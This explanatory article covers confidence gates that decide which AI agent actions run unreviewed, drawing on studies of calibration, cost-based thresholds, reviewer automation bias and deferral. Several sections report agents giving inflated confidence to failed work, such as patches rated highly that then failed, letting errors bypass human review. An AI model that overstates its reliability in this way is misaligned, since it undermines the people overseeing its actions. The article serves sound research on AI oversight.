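# Gating AI agents' actions on self-reported confidence, and the automation bias it invites

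## What is a confidence gate?

A confidence gate is a rule that decides which of an AI agent's actions run on their own and which wait for a person. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running a command, sending a message or making a payment. The agent gives each proposed action a number for how likely it is to be right. If the number reaches a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, a person approves or rejects it first. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, propose the gate as a middle course between reviewing every action, which limits the agent to the reviewers' speed, and reviewing none, which lets every mistake take effect. The gate can fail in two ways: the agent may give a wrong action a high number, so that nobody reviews it, or the person may approve a wrong action that the gate held back. Psychologists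 call the habit behind the second failure automation bias, and they studied it in cockpits long before AI agents existed.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and the gate's threshold is 0.90. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches a photo. The agent looks up the order, proposes a $38 refund and reports a confidence of 0.96. Because this is above the threshold, the refund is paid without an employee seeing the case. This is a passed action. Another customer asks for a $420 refund on a coat ten days after the return window closed, saying that someone at the shop promised an extension. The agent proposes to pay but reports a confidence of 0.71, so the gate holds the payment and puts the case in a queue (escalation). An employee, the reviewer, then opens the case and approves or rejects the refund.

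The shop has to choose the threshold and the contents of the reviewer's screen in advance. The threshold trades the reviewer's time against the damage from a wrong refund, and *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives it from those two factors. The screen has to show the proposed refund and the order record, but the agent's confidence of 0.71 and its argument for paying are optional. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple version of this choice by asking participants whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. The researchers told them the model's prediction, that the model had left the case to a human, both, or neither, and this changed how accurate they were.

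### Where the number comes from

The 0.96 and the 0.71 are self-reported confidence, which means the developer prompts the model for a probability and the model writes one. Developers can also get a confidence number without asking the model for it.

A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each. Anyone with access to those probabilities can average their logarithms over the answer to get a confidence score. Alves and Vermeersch got a useful score from the tokens of the answer itself, but a much weaker one when they included the formatting and explanation around it. Another method is to pose the decision as a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of the options, as *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) does in an assistant for business price quotes.

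Another source of confidence scores is agreement, which the developer measures by running the model several times on the same input and counting how often it gives the same answer. This takes extra computation; Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, drew ten answers per question. Agreement is harder to judge for actions, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a service may return different ones, so someone has to define what counts as "the same action" for each task. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) also points out that deployed frontier agents are close to deterministic, so their repeated samples mostly agree whether they are right or wrong.

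The last option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is correct. Alves and Vermeersch trained one with 2,305 parameters, and fitting it took under two minutes once they had stored the activations. A probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

Stated confidence is popular largely because, as Lin and colleagues note, it needs only the model's text output, and it adds little to the cost of each action. But the answer depends heavily on how the developer asks. Ghosh and colleagues put the same questions to five small models in three formats: a confidence from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and an option to pass under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers. The rank correlations between the formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where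 1 means they put the questions in identical order, which suggests that the formats don't all measure the same thing. Even on questions where a model had stated a confidence of 90 or more, it passed 26.8% of the time when given the option. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and a commercial agent may do better, but a developer who has tried only one wording can't tell.

### Confidence in a step and confidence in a task

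A confidence score also has to refer to a specific outcome. The refund agent looks up an order, checks the policy, makes a payment and writes to the customer. Its 0.96 could be the probability that the payment is the right next step, or that the whole case will end well, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, and one failed step ruins it. Every step clears a threshold of 0.90, but the task has only about a 67% chance of success ($0.98^{20}$).

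Real steps are rarely independent, so multiplying is not safe either. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance, the product is 25%, and the true chance that both succeed is 50%. Now let the second step succeed only on tails. Each step still has its 50%, the product is still 25%, and the task always fails. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

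$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The confidence in each step carries no information about $\rho$. A gate on single steps can therefore work exactly as its designers intended while the tasks fail at a rate nobody set. (Agents that notice a failed step and retry it escape some of this arithmetic.)

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be "accurate" in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so about 90% of the actions given 90% confidence should turn out right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right actions above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right action has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

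Suppose the refund agent proposes ten refunds, eight right and two wrong, and reports 0.80 confidence for each. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the refunds at 0.80 are right. But it has no discrimination (AUROC 0.5) because right and wrong refunds get the same score. No threshold helps, since all ten pass if it is 0.80 or below and all ten go to the reviewer if it is higher. Now suppose the agent reports 0.99 for the eight right refunds and 0.95 for the two wrong ones. It ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, since both refunds at 0.95 are wrong. A shop that trusts these numbers and sets its threshold at 0.90 pays out both wrong refunds, but a shop that checks past cases first can set it at 0.97 and send both to the reviewer.

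So a gate can still work with poorly calibrated scores if someone measures the miscalibration. Poor discrimination is much worse, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order. Alves and Vermeersch compared several scores on 10,705 answers from one small model, 81% of them correct. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between score and success rate, and the last column is the share of answers a gate could pass while keeping 95% of the passed answers correct.

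| Signal | Calibration error | AUROC | Share passed at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

The better calibrated the confidence measure, the less useful it was. The stated number took only eight distinct values, most of them near the model's average accuracy, so it could look calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A standard rescaling against known outcomes cut the probe's calibration error to 0.006 without changing how it ranked answers. Nearly all of these were questions about a short passage, and the model had 2 billion parameters, so the 0.57 may well be pessimistic for a large agent. The pattern does appear beyond that model, however. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement among samples,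 but also about half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Both properties hold only for the cases they were measured on. If the shop starts selling furniture, which has different return rules and different kinds of damage, the refund requests will no longer resemble the ones it used to pick the threshold. This change is called distribution shift, and it may cause the old threshold to let through far more errors.

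### Neighbouring designs and an older idea

A confidence gate is different from a rule that requires approval for fixed classes of action. The shop could require a manager's signature on every refund above $200. The coat refund would then go to a person because of its price, regardless of the agent's confidence, so an overconfident agent could not get around the rule. Many systems use both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a combined rule that escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is below the threshold, it is irreversible, or it costs more than the agent may spend alone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes a looser arrangement, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the work continues.

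Liu and Du's quoting assistant shows what each part contributes. A quote with a discount above 8% or a profit margin below 5% goes to a manager, whatever the models' output. For the rest, the system settles the decision if its confidence is high enough and otherwise hands it to the salesperson. Over 1,512 simulated decisions the fixed rules sent 42.5% to the manager, the system settled 38.0% and the salesperson got 19.5%. There were 49 risky decisions that no fixed rule covered. The assistant escalated 11 of them to the manager, left 23 to the salesperson and missed 15. Rules alone would have missed all 49, so the gate earned its place here, though nearly a third of the unforeseen risks still got past it. (It used option probabilities. The same model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, against 0.016.)

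The other similar mechanism is a separate classifier that judges each action. In *AgentTrust* (2026), fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a second language model reads the remaining actions in context and returns a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. The system acts on the second model's objection only if that confidence is high, so high confidence stops an action, whereas in a confidence gate it lets the action run.

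The idea is older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, and showed how errors fall as rejections rise. Later research on selective prediction studies models that answer some cases and hand the rest to a person. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish between declining because an input fits more than one answer (ambiguity) and declining because it is unlike the training data (novelty). Methods for "learning to defer" also use the human expert's error rate to decide which cases to hand over. Bondi and colleagues object that most of this research assumed people judge a case the same way inside such a system as they would alone.

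### The reviewer, and the two routes for a wrong action

Automation bias is the reason to doubt that assumption. It includes following a machine's wrong advice, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call an error of commission in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. In the refund queue, a reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the coat refund because the agent proposed it, even though the expired return window is in plain view. Staff make an error of omission when they miss a duplicate refund that went out at 0.97 because they took the quiet queue as a sign that all was well. Complacency, a related problem, is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both problems in novices and experts,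 and concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

The design of a confidence gate invites both kinds of error. Letting an action pass implies to staff that it needs no attention. An escalated action still arrives as a recommendation, with the refund filled in and an approve button beside it, even though it was escalated because the agent reported low confidence.

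A wrong action can therefore take effect by two routes. It passes and nobody sees it, or it goes to the reviewer and the reviewer approves it. If $U$ wrong actions pass, $E$ wrong actions go to the reviewer, and the reviewer stops a share $c$ of those (the catch rate), the number that take effect is

$$U+E(1-c).$$

Research on confidence scores mostly concerns $U$, but with a good score, most of the errors are in $E$. At the 95% target, Alves and Vermeersch's probe would pass 621 of every 1,000 answers, about 31 of them wrong, and send the other 379 to review, about 163 of them wrong. If the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, they will still approve about 33 wrong answers, slightly more than passed the gate, bringing the total to about 64 undetected errors.

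One remedy is to raise the threshold, at the extreme until the reviewer sees every answer. The reviewer then sees all 194 wrong answers and, at the same catch rate, misses only 39. But the reviewer now has to read 1,000 answers instead of 379, and only 19% of them are wrong, down from 43%. If the longer, duller queue lowers the catch rate below about 67%, full review lets through more errors than the gate did.

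## Where should the threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on the action. The gate has to weigh the time a reviewer would spend checking the action against the time and money likely to be needed to correct mistakes if no one checked.

### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is right, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong action that takes effect, and $c_l$ the cost of one review. An action that runs unreviewed costs nothing if it is right and $c_w$ if it is wrong, which averages $(1-p)c_w$. Sending it to a reviewer who never makes a mistake costs $c_l$ every time. So review is cheaper when $c_l<(1-p)c_w$, which rearranges to

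$$p<1-\frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75. At twenty times it is 0.95, and at a hundred times 0.99. If an error costs less than a review, review is never worthwhile. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the threshold set by this ratio is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated. They also show that if the agent's confidence is always 0.05 too high, a gate set at 0.95 behaves exactly like a gate set at 0.90 with calibrated confidence.

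Setting the threshold requires cost estimates. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) estimates the cost of a review as the reviewer's hourly rate times the time taken, and the cost of an undetected error as the revenue lost when customers leave because of it. The error cost is much less certain than the review cost. Doubling it would raise a threshold of 0.95 to 0.975, and halving it would lower the threshold to 0.90.

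The rule so far also assumes a perfect reviewer, as do many evaluations of such systems, according to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). Suppose instead that the reviewer's catch rate is $d$. Review now costs $c_l$ plus the damage from the errors that the reviewer misses, $(1-d)(1-p)c_w$. It is cheaper than letting the action run when $c_l<d(1-p)c_w$, so the threshold becomes

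$$p<1-\frac{c_l}{d\,c_w}.$$

When the reviewer is weaker, the threshold should be lower, so that fewer actions go to review. This is counterintuitive, because the natural reaction to sloppy checking is to demand more of it.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) models a fallible reviewer differently. It assumes that a reviewed item is wrong with a fixed probability $r_H$, however confident the model was, which gives a threshold of $1-r_H-c_l/c_w$. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model. A fixed error rate suits a clerk who rereads the invoice from scratch, but people reviewing an agent's actions usually look at a finished proposal and press approve or reject, so a catch rate suits them better.

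The choice between these models matters most when errors do a lot of damage. With a catch rate, the threshold approaches 1 as $c_w$ grows, even if the reviewer is poor, because review can only remove errors. With a fixed error rate, the threshold never exceeds $1-r_H$. A clerk who gets 5% of invoices wrong should not redo the work of an agent that gets 3% wrong, no matter how much money is involved. The environmental system in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* was already right on 93.05% of the cases it escalated, so a reviewer who decided those cases afresh but less accurately would have added errors.

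### An example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments. A review costs 10 and a wrong payment costs 200, so the confidence threshold is $1-10/200=0.95$. The agent reports a confidence of 0.97 for 9,000 payments, which run without review, and 0.80 for the other 1,000, which go to a reviewer.

If the agent is perfectly calibrated, 270 of the payments that run without review are wrong. The queue holds another 200 wrong payments, and a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.6 stops 120 of these and approves 80. In total, 350 wrong payments go out, about three-quarters of them from the group in which the agent was confident. The rule lets those 270 errors through by design, because they do 54,000 of damage, whereas reviewing all 9,000 payments in that group would cost 90,000.

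A catch rate of 0.6 lowers the threshold to about 0.917, but the same actions fall below it because the agent never reports a confidence between 0.917 and 0.95.

Now suppose the agent is overconfident, and only 90% of the payments it rates at 0.97 are right. Then 900 of the 9,000 payments that skip review are wrong. The reviewer's queue is unchanged, so nothing looks different until complaints arrive. Since 0.90 is below the 0.917 threshold, all 9,000 payments should have gone to review, despite the expense.

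Or suppose the agent is calibrated but the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, a rate researchers have recorded for people checking agents' actions. The threshold falls to about 0.63. Reviewing the 1,000 doubtful payments costs 10,000 but stops only about 27 wrong ones, worth 5,440, so the company would do better to let all 1,000 run without review. Reviewing this group pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least a quarter of the errors.

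The table gives the total cost, reviews plus damage, of three policies.

| Situation | Review nothing | Gate at 0.95 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated agent, reviewer catches 60% | 94,000 | **80,000** | 137,600 |
| Payments rated 0.97 are right 90% of the time, reviewer catches 60% | 220,000 | 206,000 | **188,000** |
| Calibrated agent, reviewer catches 13.6% | **94,000** | 98,560 | 181,216 |

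A different option is best in each row, even though the agent reports the same confidence in all three. To find out which row describes its situation, the company has to check how many passed payments were wrong and how many bad ones the reviewer approved.

### What the formula leaves out

A reviewer can also reject a right action. If this happens to a share $f$ of right actions and costs $c_r$ each time, review pays when

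$$p<\frac{d\,c_w-c_l}{d\,c_w+f\,c_r}.$$

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides real values for $d$ and $f$. In the study, 80 people approved or denied an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With a short description of the action, people stopped 45% of the unsafe requests and rejected 8.3% of the legitimate ones. With a screen that spelled out the consequences, they stopped 75.8% and rejected 14.2%. Using the payment costs from the example, and 20 for a wrongly rejected payment, the threshold is 0.87 with the first screen and 0.92 with the second. But the median decision took 33 seconds with the second screen, against 16 with the first. If that doubles the cost of a review, the second screen's threshold drops to 0.85, so a better screen doesn't always justify sending people more cases.

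Delay adds to the cost of review, and it grows with the queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed review cost with a marginal cost $M$, which includes the extra waiting that one more case causes. The threshold is then $1-M/c_w$, which falls as the queue grows. Suppose each hour a payment waits costs 1, and the reviewer clears one case every two hours on average. A payment that joins an empty queue waits two hours, so $M$ is 12 and the threshold is 0.94. A payment that joins nine others waits about twenty hours, so $M$ is 30 and the threshold is 0.85. Later arrivals also wait longer, so the true threshold is even lower. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their thresholds are too high for a reviewer who misses errors.

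They also address a problem with learning the threshold while the agent is in use. Nobody checks the actions that pass, so the company doesn't learn whether the agent's confidence in them was justified. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to go well, the gate may start passing everything at that level and never collect the evidence that would correct it. To prevent this, their algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so it escalates more actions at the start.

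The formula's hardest omission to fix is that the catch rate, $d$, varies. Reviewers tend to do worse on cases that are hard for the model, so a catch rate measured on ordinary work will be too high for the review queue. The threshold also determines what enters the queue, which affects how carefully people check it. If a company calculates a new threshold from last month's catch rate, applying that threshold may change the rate. The formula is still useful, but someone has to measure $d$ again after every change of threshold.

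### Different stakes need different thresholds

The derivation allows $c_w$ to differ between actions. In the refund example, suppose a review costs $3 and a wrong refund loses the amount paid. The threshold is then about 0.92 for the $38 kettle and 0.993 for the $420 coat. If the agent reported 0.96 for both, the kettle refund should run and the coat refund should wait, because the expected losses are about $1.50 and $17, compared with $3 for a review. A $2.50 refund should never wait, because a review costs more than the refund. Any single threshold will either waste reviews on small refunds or let through large ones that should wait. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* draws the same conclusion for the fields of a financial document, which differ in what an error costs and in how well people check them.

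Mandatory approval is the extreme case. If wrongly deleting a customer database costs 100,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.99999. Confidence at that level is impractical to verify, because even 300,000 test cases without a single error would only just support it. It is simpler to drop the confidence score and require approval for every such action. This safeguard still depends on the reviewer. With a catch rate of 0.136, about six out of seven wrong deletions would still go ahead.

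In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how much the stakes matter. Each agent carried out runs of 20 actions, of which 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. A gate could have an action verified automatically, try it in a sandbox if it was reversible, or send it to a person if it was irreversible and serious enough. All the gates had these options and the same computing budget, so they differed only in how they chose which actions to check. The researchers measured the share of runs in which at least one high-consequence action failed.

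When the gate ranked actions by their probability of failure alone, 14.75% of runs ended in serious harm. When it multiplied that probability by the consequence of failure, 5.82% did. CASEL, which also weighs the burden of each kind of check, had a rate of 7.02%, with about 30% fewer requests for human approval than the gate that used the product. Ranking by consequence alone gave the lowest rate, 4.38%. That gate let more small errors through and completed fewer tasks, but its result is evidence against treating confidence as the main thing a gate needs.

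These figures depend on assumptions about how well the checks work. The simulated human approval left only 4% of failures in place, far fewer than the people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment left. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, serious harm under CASEL tripled to 21.0%, compared with 24.3% for the gate that used failure probability alone. Accounting for the stakes still reduced harm, but the weak checks were the bigger problem.

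### Can the model apply the rule itself?

A developer could ask the agent to decide when to escalate, instead of having software compare its reported confidence with a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The main tasks used records of real decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

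In the first turn of each trial, the model read a case and made a prediction. The case usually included a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. In the second turn, the model was shown its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a person. The researchers could vary the hint to see how the model's choices changed with the evidence it had about its own accuracy.

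All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy they required varied widely. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rate and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same company. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so the fitted line stayed above one half even for a perfect prediction. By the cost rule, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven times as much, though nobody had given them these figures. Larger models were more cautious in some families and less cautious in others, so a company that upgrades its model may change its escalation policy without meaning to.

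DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. That estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages hid some of the error. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These estimates come from the models' behaviour, not from stated confidence, and some of the escalation curves were bumpy, so any single estimate is rough. Overconfidence was also largely independent of caution. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most of the time.

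Telling a model the costs of errors and reviews helped, mainly if it also had room to reason. The table shows the share of escalation decisions that were optimal when an error cost four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
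| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better when the model was given the hint. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. With the standard wording, the model then made the right choice in 100% of cases, even on the film task, which it had not seen in training. When they removed the hint, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because it did the same calculation with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact number matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the cost rule but nothing about its own reliability, which it would need to know in deployment, where there is usually no hint.

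Results were worse in an experiment without hints. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let models answer or decline exam questions, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0.1 points, the best policy was to answer almost anything; at 100 points, it was to answer only when 99% confident. The models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence in deciding.

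Wang and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence and applied the right threshold themselves. All ten models scored better on a set of very hard questions. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 and above. That is a large gain, but all ten models still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Their stated confidence was far too high for questions this hard, and a correct threshold can't fix that. The threshold therefore belongs in ordinary code, where the company can set it, and the company should correct the agent's stated confidence against known outcomes before comparing the two.

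### Learning to defer

The cost rule represents the reviewer with a single number, but a reviewer is good at some cases and bad at others. It is better to ask whether the agent or the reviewer is more likely to get a particular case right. Researchers who study learning to defer try to answer this by training models on records of what the human decided as well as on the correct answers.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* with a medical example. A model is unreliable at detecting melanomas without pigment, so an ordinary gate would send these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the call despite its uncertainty. They show that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty to every case handed over, is a special case in which the reviewer does equally well on every case.

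To test this, they simulated a decision-maker who predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It had information the model lacked, but they made it unreliable for younger defendants by reversing 30% of its decisions about them. The model that had learned to defer passed more of the older defendants to the decision-maker and kept more of the younger ones, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. A threshold on the model's confidence could not have done this, because that confidence doesn't reflect where the human is unreliable.

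Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the general rule that, if only accuracy matters, the system should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on a case as the model is with its best answer. They argue for learning the predictions and the decision to defer together, rather than estimating the two chances separately and comparing them. Joint training lets a model of limited size fit the cases the expert gets wrong, at the expense of those the expert handles well. On small photographs labelled by ordinary people, who were right about 95.2% of the time, the joint method reached 96.3% accuracy. Comparing separate estimates gave 95.1%, no better than leaving every photograph to the people. On a hate speech detection task, the two methods performed about equally.

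A company that rents its agent can't do much of this, because it can't retrain the model to account for its reviewers' weaknesses. It can still estimate a separate catch rate for each kind of action. Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $3, and employees catch 80% of refunds that break the return policy but only 10% of those with a forged photograph. The confidence threshold below which review is worthwhile is then about 0.96 for policy violations and 0.70 for forgeries. Sending these employees more suspected forgeries would waste their time, and the company would do better to spend the money on a tool that detects forged images.

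In both papers, the human decides without seeing the model's proposal, so a company has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors when using the real approval screen.

### How often to ask during a long task

A gate applied to each action separately can pass every step of a task that fails as a whole. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a model that accounts for all the steps since the last check.

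They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start, read forward until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. Checking only at the end therefore risks a long search and a lot of repeated work, but checking every step takes so much time that one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

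The model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish correctly. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. The expected remaining time is

$$T(i,j)=t_{\text{check}}+P_{ij}V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}Q_m\bigl(D_m+R_m+V(m-1)\bigr).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that all the steps since $i$ are right, and $Q_m$ is the chance that the first mistake is at step $m$. $D_m$ is the time the user needs to find and explain that mistake, and $R_m$ the time the agent needs to redo the work from there to step $j$. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time to finish from a confirmed step $k$. There is always a check at the end, so an algorithm can start there and work backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every step. Checks come closer together when steps are unreliable or slow to redo.

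Zhou and colleagues tried this with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's checkpoints and 265 with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%, and 81% of the participants preferred the checkpoints. Nearly all of the saving came from runs with early mistakes, which took about 29% less time. Runs with mistakes in the middle took about 2% less, and runs with late mistakes took 4.5% more. Six of the seven runs that each person supervised contained a mistake, but under the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none. Extra checks only add time to a run without mistakes, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

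The model assumes that a user who looks at a checkpoint always notices if something has gone wrong. It also counts only time, and it assumes that a mistake can be undone by going back and repeating the steps. A payment to the wrong account or an email to the wrong person can't be undone that way, so Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work consider mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy.

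## Do agents know when they are about to fail?

Agents often report high confidence in work that turns out to be wrong. In 2026, researchers compared agents' stated confidence with their results in coding, web research, document search and data analysis, and usually found it too high. How well it separated successes from failures varied more, from barely better than chance on some tasks to good enough for gating actions on others.

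### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks that require changes to real software projects, typically across several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. The test therefore measures how well agents judge the work of other agents that use the same model, rather than their own.

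The researchers collected estimates at different points. Before the work, the judging agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes). In one version of the final review, they also prompted the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
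|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after a bug hunt | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The ordinary review gave 72% of the failed patches a probability of 0.70 or more, so a gate set at 0.70 would have let them through. The bug hunt cut this to 45%, at a little over twice the cost per task. It had the best calibration for all three models, but the estimates were still far too high. (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found the same tendency in the accuracy they inferred from models' escalation choices.)

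Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews did, even though the agent making them had seen less. The difference is small, and with only 22 to 35 successes per model it could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. On a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting it could not look up. The agent that reviewed the tidy patch gave it 82%, and the patch failed.

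Asking agents to look for bugs sometimes reduced their overconfidence. In one case, an agent doing an ordinary review gave an 85% chance of working to a one-line patch that added an identifier to a library catalogue. The bug-hunting agent noticed that another function would drop the new identifier from the output, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. But none of the judging agents could run the code, and a reviewer with a working test suite might do considerably better.

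Confidence estimates made during a task were hard to use for predicting failure. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. A company that escalated whenever confidence dropped would interrupt good work about as often as bad.

### Why long tasks are harder to judge than single answers

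A model that answers a question has one output to assess, while an agent's success also depends on steps it has not yet taken and on what its tools return. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, describe three difficulties: errors that build up over a run, noise from outside the model, and the high cost of collecting examples with known outcomes.

An early mistake can also distort later evidence. For example, an agent that has to pay a supplier might open the record of another company with a similar name. The address, bank details and past invoices all match each other because they all belong to the wrong company. Each lookup seems to confirm the payment, so the agent's confidence may rise as it gets closer to sending the money.

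Agents also recover from bad starts, so low confidence early in a task doesn't reliably predict failure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open-weight models on research questions that took many searches to answer. The agents reported their confidence at every step. Confidence at the final step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

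The main reason seems to be that the agents kept changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average was 8.5 changes. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent soon drops that line. Before the last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15. Five steps after that change, it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

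An agent working in a command line has to deal with the effects of any file it has rewritten, whereas one reading web pages can simply read another. On command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point for three models, and the agents changed direction less often. These results are better than those Kaddour and colleagues found for coding, possibly because the tasks differed or because the agent doing the work gave the estimate.

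Even with the good final scores, a gate would miss many wrong answers. Across the research tasks, 76% of wrong answers had a final confidence below 0.90, so a gate at 0.90 would have passed the other 24%. Since about 62% of all runs failed, roughly a third of the answers that passed would have been wrong. A gate at 0.80 would have passed more than half of the wrong answers.

An agent that only delivers a report can wait until the end to state its confidence. Li and colleagues got better results by restarting runs that ended with low confidence than by making the agent stop and reconsider midway. But an agent that sends emails or payments along the way needs a reliable confidence estimate before each one.

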